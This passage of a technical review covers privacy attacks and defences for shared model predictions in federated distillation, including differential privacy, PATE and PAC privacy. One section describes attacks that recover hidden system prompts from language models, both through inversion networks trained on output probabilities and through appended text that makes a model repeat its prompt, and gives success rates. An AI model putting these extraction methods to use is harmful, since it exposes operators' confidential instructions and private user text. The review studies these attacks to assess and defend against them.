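An attacker may still be able to recover individual records from a model's outputs when the model changes. Updates-Leak describes an attack that compares a model's outputs before and after an update to reconstruct the records used in the update. The attacker needs data from the same distribution as the private records and has to train many imitation models. A server in federated distillation also sees a client's outputs change from round to round. But a client normally trains on its whole private dataset in each round and also learns from the other clients' predictions, so the change does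 not come from a few new records alone.

A common way to measure the success of face reconstruction can also be wrong. Many studies train a second classifier on the same private photographs and count an attack as successful if this classifier identifies the right person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tested such classifiers on reconstructions that did not look like the target. In three tests, the classifiers still identified 74% to 98% of these images as the target, compared with less than 1% of ordinary photographs of other people. The attacks had searched for images that score highly for a class, and such images can fool a second classifier with similar training.

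Takahashi and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it compares pixels directly instead of using a classifier. L-Attack also searches for high-scoring images, so some of its output could be misleading in the same way, though its digits are recognisable by eye.

### Recovering hidden prompts

With language models, an attacker sometimes does see predictions for the private input itself. Companies that build services on a language model often place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text, and the model's output depends on them. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes a second case, in which several computers share the work of running a model and the last one has access to the output for someone else's prompt.

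When an attacker tries to recover a secret prompt, the model's weights are fixed and its output depends directly on the private text, whereas in federated distillation the input is public and the private data affects the output only through training. A high recovery rate for prompts is therefore not evidence that training records can be recovered at a similar rate.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed that the probabilities for a single next token can be enough to recover a prompt. They first tested how much these probabilities reveal about earlier words by replacing one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and comparing the model's predictions before and after. When the changed word was far back in the text, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions was close to zero, but many of the stored digits still differed. The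 divergence mostly reflects the most likely tokens, while much of the information about earlier words is in the probabilities of unlikely ones, which someone who sees only the top token would miss.

They then trained an inversion network, itself a language model, on pairs of prompts and probabilities from Llama 2, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The training data came from a collection of 2.33 million instructions. On held-out prompts of at most 64 tokens, the network recovered 26.6% of the prompts word for word from the base model's probabilities and 23.4% from the chat version's.

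A simpler attack added text meant to make the model repeat its prompt. The best of 20 such texts recovered 36.5% of prompts from the base model, more than the inversion network did, but none from the chat version. Chat training had made the model much less likely to repeat its prompt but had not removed traces of the prompt from its probabilities.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by using the probabilities for many successive tokens. Full probabilities take up too much space, so the method compresses them using the fact that the model's last layer is linear. In the earlier three-token model, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, so a hidden state of (2, 1) gives logits of 2, 1 and 3. Subtracting the third log-probability from the other two gives −1 and −2, which are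 the two hidden numbers with their signs flipped and their order swapped. An attacker who knows as many of these differences as there are hidden numbers has all the information in the full prediction. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this means about 4,600 log-probabilities per token instead of 100,277.

The table shows the share of prompts that each method recovered word for word from Llama 2 Chat. The networks were trained on general instructions, so programming requests and conversations were new kinds of prompt for them.

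| Method | What the attacker sees | General instructions | Programming requests | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities for one token | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| An earlier text-based method | Generated text | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities for one token | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities for 64 tokens | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

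With one token, compression made little difference on general instructions, as expected, since it discards almost nothing. The gains came from reading more tokens. Models tend to repeat or paraphrase parts of the prompt as they answer, so some of its words can be recovered only from later tokens. For a network trained on 16 tokens per prompt, reading 32 tokens instead of 16 raised recovery of programming requests from 23.4% to 56.7%.

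The attack recovered only about a third of general instructions from Llama 3 Instruct, which Nazir and colleagues suggest is due to that model's more thorough training in safety and following instructions. It also transferred poorly to Mistral 7B, a model from another company, where a network trained on Llama 2 recovered fewer of the prompt's words than the text-based method did. To train the network, an attacker therefore needs to run a very large number of known prompts through the target model or one very like it.

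System prompts were much harder to recover than user prompts. Nazir and colleagues scored the guesses with token F1, which combines the share of guessed tokens that are correct with the share of the prompt's tokens that the guess includes. The score was 38% on one collection of system prompts and 34% on another, compared with 89% for general instructions. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51% and 44%.

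Prompt recovery could matter for distillation when the teacher's input contains private text, such as the doctor's notes in the on-policy methods that Lu and colleagues studied. Anyone who receives the teacher's next-token probabilities has a prediction for every token of the answer, as the attackers above did. Lu and colleagues attacked the trained student, not these probabilities. Doctors' notes are often longer and more varied than the short instructions in the prompt-recovery experiments, so full recovery would probably be rare, but partial recovery could still reveal a diagnosis.

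## Limiting what shared predictions reveal

Membership attacks on shared predictions rely on small differences in a model's confidence, which a student may not need in order to learn the task. The simplest defences therefore send less detail. Freire, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, reviewed 51 studies of federated distillation and found that 67% discussed privacy little or not at all. They describe distillation alone as weak protection and say that differential privacy can strengthen it.

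### Hard labels and withheld predictions

Suppose a client's model gives "cat" a probability of 0.999 for a photograph it trained on and 0.95 for one it has never seen. On the scale that the likelihood-ratio attack uses, these are 6.9 and 2.9, which are far apart. If the client rounds its probabilities to the nearest seventh, as some methods do to save bandwidth, both probabilities become 1. Sharing only a hard label also removes the difference, which fits Abourayya and colleagues' finding that hard labels leaked less than soft ones.

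Hard labels hide class shares less well. The client with 77% cats sent soft labels for one cat, one dog and one truck photograph, and the server used them to estimate its class shares. Its hard labels would be "cat", "cat" and "truck", because it slightly preferred "cat" for the dog. The server would then estimate 67% cats, no dogs and 33% trucks. This estimate is cruder than the one from soft labels, but it still shows that cats are the largest class.

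A client can also refuse to send predictions for public inputs that match its private records. Shi and colleagues tested two attacks that work around this defense on CIFAR-10, using co-op LiRA. In one, the server trains a student on the client's other logits and uses the student's prediction for the missing record. In the other, it adds random noise to the suspected photograph and uses the client's predictions for the altered copies. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attacks identified 4.53% and 4.23% of the training records, compared with 20–22% when clients sent everything in the first round. Withholding therefore prevented about four fifths of the detections, but the attacks still flagged members more than four times as often as non-members. Shi and colleagues used a simple method to generate the altered copies and expect more careful choices to work better.

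If a client withholds predictions only for records in its training data, the server can identify those records from the missing predictions. To prevent this, the client would also have to withhold predictions for some other inputs, and each withheld prediction leaves the student models with less to learn from.

### Perturbing the logits

*Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* introduces AdaMSA, an attack in which the server copies a client's model, and proposes a defence called FedLP. With FedLP, the client does the following in each round:

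1. It draws one random number Z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. For each class in turn, it adds Z to that class's logit on every public input and calculates how much this would change the gradients in the attacker's training. It does not know the attacker's model, so it uses its own model from the previous round instead.
3. It uploads the logits with Z added to the class that changed the gradients most.

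If Z is 0.5 and the chosen class is "dog", the logits for the cat photograph change from 4, 2 and −1 to 4, 2.5 and −1, and the probability of "cat" falls from 0.876 to 0.813. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and perturbed soft labels is at most σ²/4 on average, so the client can keep the students' training targets close to the originals by choosing a small σ.

FedLP gave a better trade-off than adding ordinary noise to the logits. With handwriting as the private data, when the defences limited the copied model to about 70% accuracy, clients lost about 8 percentage points less accuracy with FedLP than with ordinary noise. With house numbers, limiting the copy to about 61% lowered the clients' accuracy by 12 points, from 71.1% without a defence to about 59%, so the copy was still slightly more accurate than the model it came from.

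Other defences also make the attacker's copy worse mainly by making the clients' models worse. On house numbers, clients that added Laplace noise reached 65.2% and the copy 67.6%, while clients that sent logits only once reached 63.4% and the copy 62.5%.

FedLP also has a structural weakness because Z is the same for every public input in a round. Adding it has the same effect as changing one bias in the client's last layer, so an attacker who guessed the class and the size of the shift could subtract it. The shift may protect even less against membership inference, which the paper did not test. If it falls on the class of the suspected records, their scores on the likelihood-ratio scale all rise by Z, so their order stays the same.

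### What differential privacy guarantees

An experiment with one attack cannot show how well a defence would hold up against a better one. Differential privacy gives a limit that applies to every attack. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, use the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible outputs,

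P(M(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(d′) ∈ S) + δ

The number δ is a small allowance, such as 0.00001, for cases where the limit fails. Smaller values of ε give more protection.

For membership inference, let S be the set of outputs that would lead an attacker to decide that a record was in the training data. If d contains the record and d′ does not, the left side is the attack's true positive rate and the probability on the right is its false positive rate. At a 1% false positive rate, the true positive rate can be at most about 1.1% for ε = 0.1, 2.7% for ε = 1 and 20% for ε = 3. Above about ε = 4.6, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the true positive rate.

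If a client trains its model with differential privacy, its predictions on fixed public inputs have at least the same protection as its parameters, because they are calculated from the parameters without using the private data again. Repeated releases that use the private data weaken the guarantee. For example, two releases with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of at most 2.

### Noisy training

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. At each step, the client shortens any record's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, to limit its effect, and then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. Shi and colleagues tested DP-SGD with DS-FL on CIFAR-10, using ten clients with similar mixes of classes. They attacked in the second round with co-op LiRA and label distribution inference.

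| Noise level | ε | Accuracy | Members caught at 1% false positives | Divergence of estimated class shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 59.09% | 15.76% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | over 10,000 | 48.68% | 2.86% | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | over 5,000 | 41.29% | 2.11% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | over 2,000 | 28.53% | 1.54% | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.34% | 1.29% | 0.10 |

The lightest noise stopped most of the membership attack and lowered accuracy by about 10 points, but its ε of 10,000 provides no meaningful formal privacy guarantee. Even at ε = 231, the factor e^ε in the guarantee is about 10¹⁰⁰, and the models were already only about twice as accurate as random guessing.

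The attack's success at the lightest noise level is consistent with an ε as low as 1.05, since e^1.05 is about 2.86. Part of the gap between this and the calculated ε of 10,000 probably arises because the calculation assumes the worst possible record and an attacker who sees every training step. Co-op LiRA may also be weaker than the best possible attack. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, so a client that relies on light noise is trusting that nobody will find a much better attack.

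Noisy training is harder on small datasets, like these clients' roughly 4,000 photographs each, because the noise hides the combined gradient of a few records more easily than that of many. Zhu and colleagues cite a best accuracy of 72.32% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 for models trained without public data, and 94.7% for a model pretrained on ImageNet. Federated clients that start from a pretrained model might therefore lose much less accuracy than Shi and colleagues' clients did.

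### Why class shares stay visible

Noisy training seemed to do little against label distribution inference when the attack was compared with randomly generated class shares. Even at ε = 231, the attack's estimates had a divergence of 0.10 from the true shares, far below the 0.42 of the random ones. But guessing 10% for every class is a tougher baseline, with a divergence of about 0.05 for clients this similar, and the attack beat it only when training had no noise. A test on clients with uneven class shares would better show whether noisy training hides those shares.

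Differential privacy for single records doesn't hide statistics about the whole dataset. Suppose a hospital has 4,000 patients, of whom 800 have a certain disease. Adding or removing one patient changes this count by at most 1, so the hospital can publish it with ε = 1 by adding Laplace noise of scale 1, a random number whose size averages 1. The error is less than 3 in 95% of cases, so anyone can see that about 20% of the patients have the disease, but the published count reveals very little about any one patient.

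To hide the share, the guarantee has to cover the client's whole dataset, so that replacing all of its records has only a limited effect on the output. A guarantee for single records is too weak, because its limit grows from ε to kε when two datasets differ by k records. With ε = 1, the limit for all 4,000 patients would be 4,000.

### PATE

Papernot and colleagues introduced Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a way to share labels instead of parameters under differential privacy.

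1. The data holder splits the private data into separate parts that share no records, and trains one teacher on each part.
2. For a public input x, each teacher votes for a class. Let nⱼ(x) be the number of votes for class j.
3. The data holder adds random noise to each count and releases only the class with the highest noisy count:

   f(x) = argmaxⱼ { nⱼ(x) + Lap(1/γ) }

Here Lap(1/γ) is Laplace noise with scale 1/γ.
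4. The data holder repeats this for a limited number of public inputs, then trains a student on these labeled inputs and other unlabeled public inputs.
5. It publishes the student and keeps the teachers private.

Each private record is in only one teacher's training data, so it can change only one vote. Changing a vote lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, however much the teacher memorised. The teachers can therefore be any kind of model. The privacy loss stops growing after step 4, because users query the student and not the teachers. The guarantee holds even against someone who has the student's parameters.

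Suppose 250 teachers vote on a photograph, with 210 votes for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 10 for "truck", and the noise scale 1/γ is 20. The noise changes the winning label about once in 2,000 tries. If the votes are instead 110, 100 and 40, the noisy count for "dog" exceeds the one for "cat" about 38% of the time.

Each label costs at most ε = 2γ, or 0.1 here. Simply adding these costs gives a high total for even a modest number of labels. Papernot and colleagues reduced it in two steps. They first used a composition theorem, which gives a lower total in exchange for a small δ:

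ε = 4Tγ² + 2γ√(2T ln(1/δ))

where T is the number of labels. They then took the votes into account. When nearly all the teachers agree, the released label would almost certainly be the same with one vote changed, so it reveals very little about any record.

| Task | Labels | ε from simple addition | ε from the formula | ε using the votes | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 10 | 5.8 | 2.04 | 98.00% |
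| House numbers (SVHN) | 1,000 | 100 | 26 | 8.19 | 90.66% |

For digits, ε = 2.04 guarantees that no attack with a 1% false positive rate can identify more than about 7.7% of training records. For house numbers, ε = 8.19 sets practically no limit at that false positive rate.

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) reduces the privacy loss further by using Gaussian noise and answering only some queries. It is best to answer queries on which the teachers agree and the student is unsure, because they add little privacy loss and teach the student the most. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) points out that using fewer teachers makes each one more accurate, since each has more labelled examples, but also makes the same noise larger relative to the vote counts. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a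 later variant that uses nearest-neighbour sampling to avoid splitting the data.

### Clients as teachers

Federated distillation resembles PATE because each client trains on its own data and predicts on public inputs. If each client were one PATE teacher, PATE's privacy guarantee would cover the client's whole dataset, because replacing all of its records would change only one vote per input. The published student would then hide the client's class proportions as well as its individual records.

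The main obstacle is having too few clients. Hiding one vote takes as much noise with 10 clients as with 250. If all ten clients vote "cat" and the noise has a scale of 20, "dog" still beats "cat" about 38% of the time, the same as in the close vote above. With ten classes, most of the released labels would be wrong.

PATE also assumes that whoever counts the votes is trustworthy. An honest-but-curious server would see every client's votes before adding the noise. If each client instead added part of the noise and the votes were combined with secure aggregation, the server would see only the noisy total. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) covers this combination and cites two federated knowledge-transfer methods, FL-PATE and FedAUXfdp.

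Alternatively, each client can randomise its own labels before sending them. Liu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation*, offer this as one way to turn a private model into a publishable student. They label synthetic images, so they need no public dataset. With C classes, the method, called randomised response, keeps the teacher's class with probability

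e^ε / (e^ε + C − 1)

and otherwise sends one of the other classes at random. With ten classes and ε = 2, the label is correct 45% of the time.

A client that did this in federated distillation would protect its whole dataset from the server, because no change to its data could raise the probability of sending any class by more than a factor of e^ε. But the privacy loss adds up over the public inputs. To keep the total ε at 1 for 5,000 inputs, with δ = 0.00001, the client could use an ε of only about 0.003 for each label. It would then send the right class 10.03% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Averaging could recover something from such labels with a very large number of clients, but not with ten.

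Gong, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Preserving Privacy in Federated Learning with Ensemble Cross-Domain Knowledge Distillation*, took a looser approach that keeps accuracy high. Like PATE, their method, FedKD, adds noise to combined predictions, but it combines logits instead of votes. After training, each client rounds its logits to 200 levels and sends them once. A central model then trains on the combined logits, with Laplace noise of scale 1 added. The table shows FedKD's results for 20 clients on CIFAR-10, with unlabelled CIFAR-100 photographs as the public data.

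| Method | Accuracy, similar clients | Accuracy, very different clients | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging (FedAvg) | 78.6% | 68.4% | 58 GB |
| FedMD | 80.4% | 69.2% | 6.24 GB |
| FedKD | 81.0% | 65.5% | 0.078 GB |

FedKD did as well as the other methods when clients had similar mixes of classes, and somewhat worse when the mixes differed. On chest X-rays, with labelled public images, its average AUC was 85.8%, compared with 85.9% for a model trained on all clients' data together. Rounding made little difference to accuracy. Noise reduced it, but a larger public dataset made up for much of the loss. A larger public dataset also helps an attacker, who can average out noise over many inputs just as a student can.

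Gong and colleagues describe this as a stronger privacy guarantee but report no total ε, and a rough calculation suggests that it would be enormous. Suppose logits run from −10 to 10 and each client has a weight of one twentieth. Changing one client's data could then shift a combined logit by up to 1, so with noise of scale 1, each logit could add 1 to the total ε. With 50,000 public inputs and ten classes, there are 500,000 logits. The method also weights each client's logit for a class by the client's share of all the training examples of that class. Unless clients hide these counts, the server learns their class proportions without an attack.

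### PAC privacy for predictions

PATE makes predictions stable by splitting the data. Zhu and colleagues instead measure how stable the predictions already are and add only as much noise as that level of stability requires. They use PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy, which limits the mutual information between the released answers and the private dataset.

1. The data holder draws 128 random subsets of its records, so that each record is in exactly half of them, and trains a model on each subset.
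2. It secretly picks one of the 128 models to answer all queries.
3. For each query, it runs all 128 models and calculates how much their hard labels vary. It adds Gaussian noise, in proportion to this variation, to the chosen model's answer and releases the class with the highest result.
4. It works out what an attacker who had seen every answer would now believe about which subset is in use, and uses these probabilities to set the noise for the next query.

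When the answer is a single number, the noise has variance V/(2b), where V is the variance of the answer over the possible subsets and b is the query's budget in nats. Step 4 is needed because a user can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. If the data holder set the noise as if the attacker had learned nothing from those answers, later answers could reveal more than their budgets allowed. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with the updated probabilities, the total leak is at most the sum of the budgets.

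The strictest budget was 2⁻³² nats per query. Suppose 127 of the 128 models label a photograph "cat" and one labels it "dog". A hard label gives each class a 0 or a 1, and the entries for "cat" and "dog" each have a variance of 0.0078 across the models. The budget requires noise with a standard deviation of about 4,100, so the released label is about equally likely to be "cat" or "dog". If all 128 models agree, the variance is zero and the label needs no noise.

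At this budget, the method therefore returns the exact answer when the models agree and a guess when they don't. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed between budgets of 2⁻¹⁶ and 2⁻³² (87.90% and 87.79%) because the noise at 2⁻¹⁶ is already large enough to hide the answer whenever any model disagrees. Without noise, the models reached 95.80%. Soft labels reached only 33.41% at 2⁻³² because different models hardly ever produce exactly the same probabilities. This is a strong reason to send hard labels under PAC privacy, even though soft labels transfer more knowledge when there is no noise.

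### From nats to success rates

One million queries at 2⁻³² nats each add up to

1,000,000 × 2⁻³² ≈ 0.000233 nats

When the total B is small, an attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether a record was in the chosen subset is at most about ½ + √(B/2). For B = 0.000233, this limit is 51.08%. The limit's margin over random guessing grows with the square root of the number of queries, so four times as many queries would only double it.

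Zhu and colleagues also tested the best possible rule for inferring membership from a given set of answers. After a million queries on photographs from the pool, the rule was right 49.85% of the time, no better than chance. With a looser budget of 2⁻¹², it identified every member after 600,000 queries, while the released labels were only about half a point more accurate (88.35%).

The privacy budget still runs out eventually, so Zhu and colleagues also trained a student that anyone can query without limit. To train it, they labelled 210,000 ImageNet photographs from the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. This used 210,000 × 2⁻³², or 0.000049 nats, of the privacy budget, which limits membership inference to 50.49% accuracy. Only 58.66% of the labels were correct. Since the amount of noise in each answer is public, they could discard labels that the noise might have changed without leaking anything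 more. The 40% they kept were more than 95% accurate.

A student trained on these labels reached 91.86% on CIFAR-10, better than the private predictions (87.79%). With only 5,000 queries, about 2,000 of which passed the filter, the student reached 64.01%. Like PATE, the method works best with many public inputs that resemble those in the private task.

### How this differs from differential privacy

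Zhu and colleagues note that a 50.49% limit on membership inference success is the same limit that differential privacy gives at ε = 0.02, but the guarantees otherwise differ. Differential privacy holds for every possible dataset and record, even if the attacker already knows all the other records. PAC privacy limits an attacker's average success when the data holder picks the training set at random, and assumes that the attacker learns about that choice only from the answers.

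This assumption matters because there are only 128 possible training sets. An attacker who knew what was in each of them, and learned from another source whether a dozen or so people were in the chosen one, could usually identify it and so learn who else was in it. A real attacker is unlikely to know the 128 subsets, but the guarantee of differential privacy would hold even if they did.

The PAC guarantee also covers only whether a record is in the chosen subset, not whether it is in the pool the data holder drew the subsets from. For a cancer clinic, the pool is the list of patients, so being in it is already the sensitive fact. The guarantee doesn't hide the pool's class proportions either. All 128 subsets have nearly the same mix of classes, so any shift this mix causes in the predictions appears in all the models, and the method adds no noise to hide it.

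In return, a data holder using PAC privacy can answer far more queries. When Zhu and colleagues gave both methods the same limit on membership inference, the accuracy of a PATE-style method fell to that of random guessing as the number of queries grew, while PAC-private predictions stayed accurate. The data holder adds the noise itself, so a client in federated distillation would not have to trust the server. But the client would have to train 128 models in every round.

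Small datasets would also make the predictions less stable. On CIFAR-100, where each model had about 250 photographs per class, accuracy fell from 77.79% without noise to 56.11% at the strictest budget. A client with 4,000 CIFAR-10 photographs would have about 200 per class in each subset. It might lose less accuracy because ten classes are easier to tell apart than 100, but its models would probably disagree much more often than models trained on half of the full CIFAR-10 dataset.
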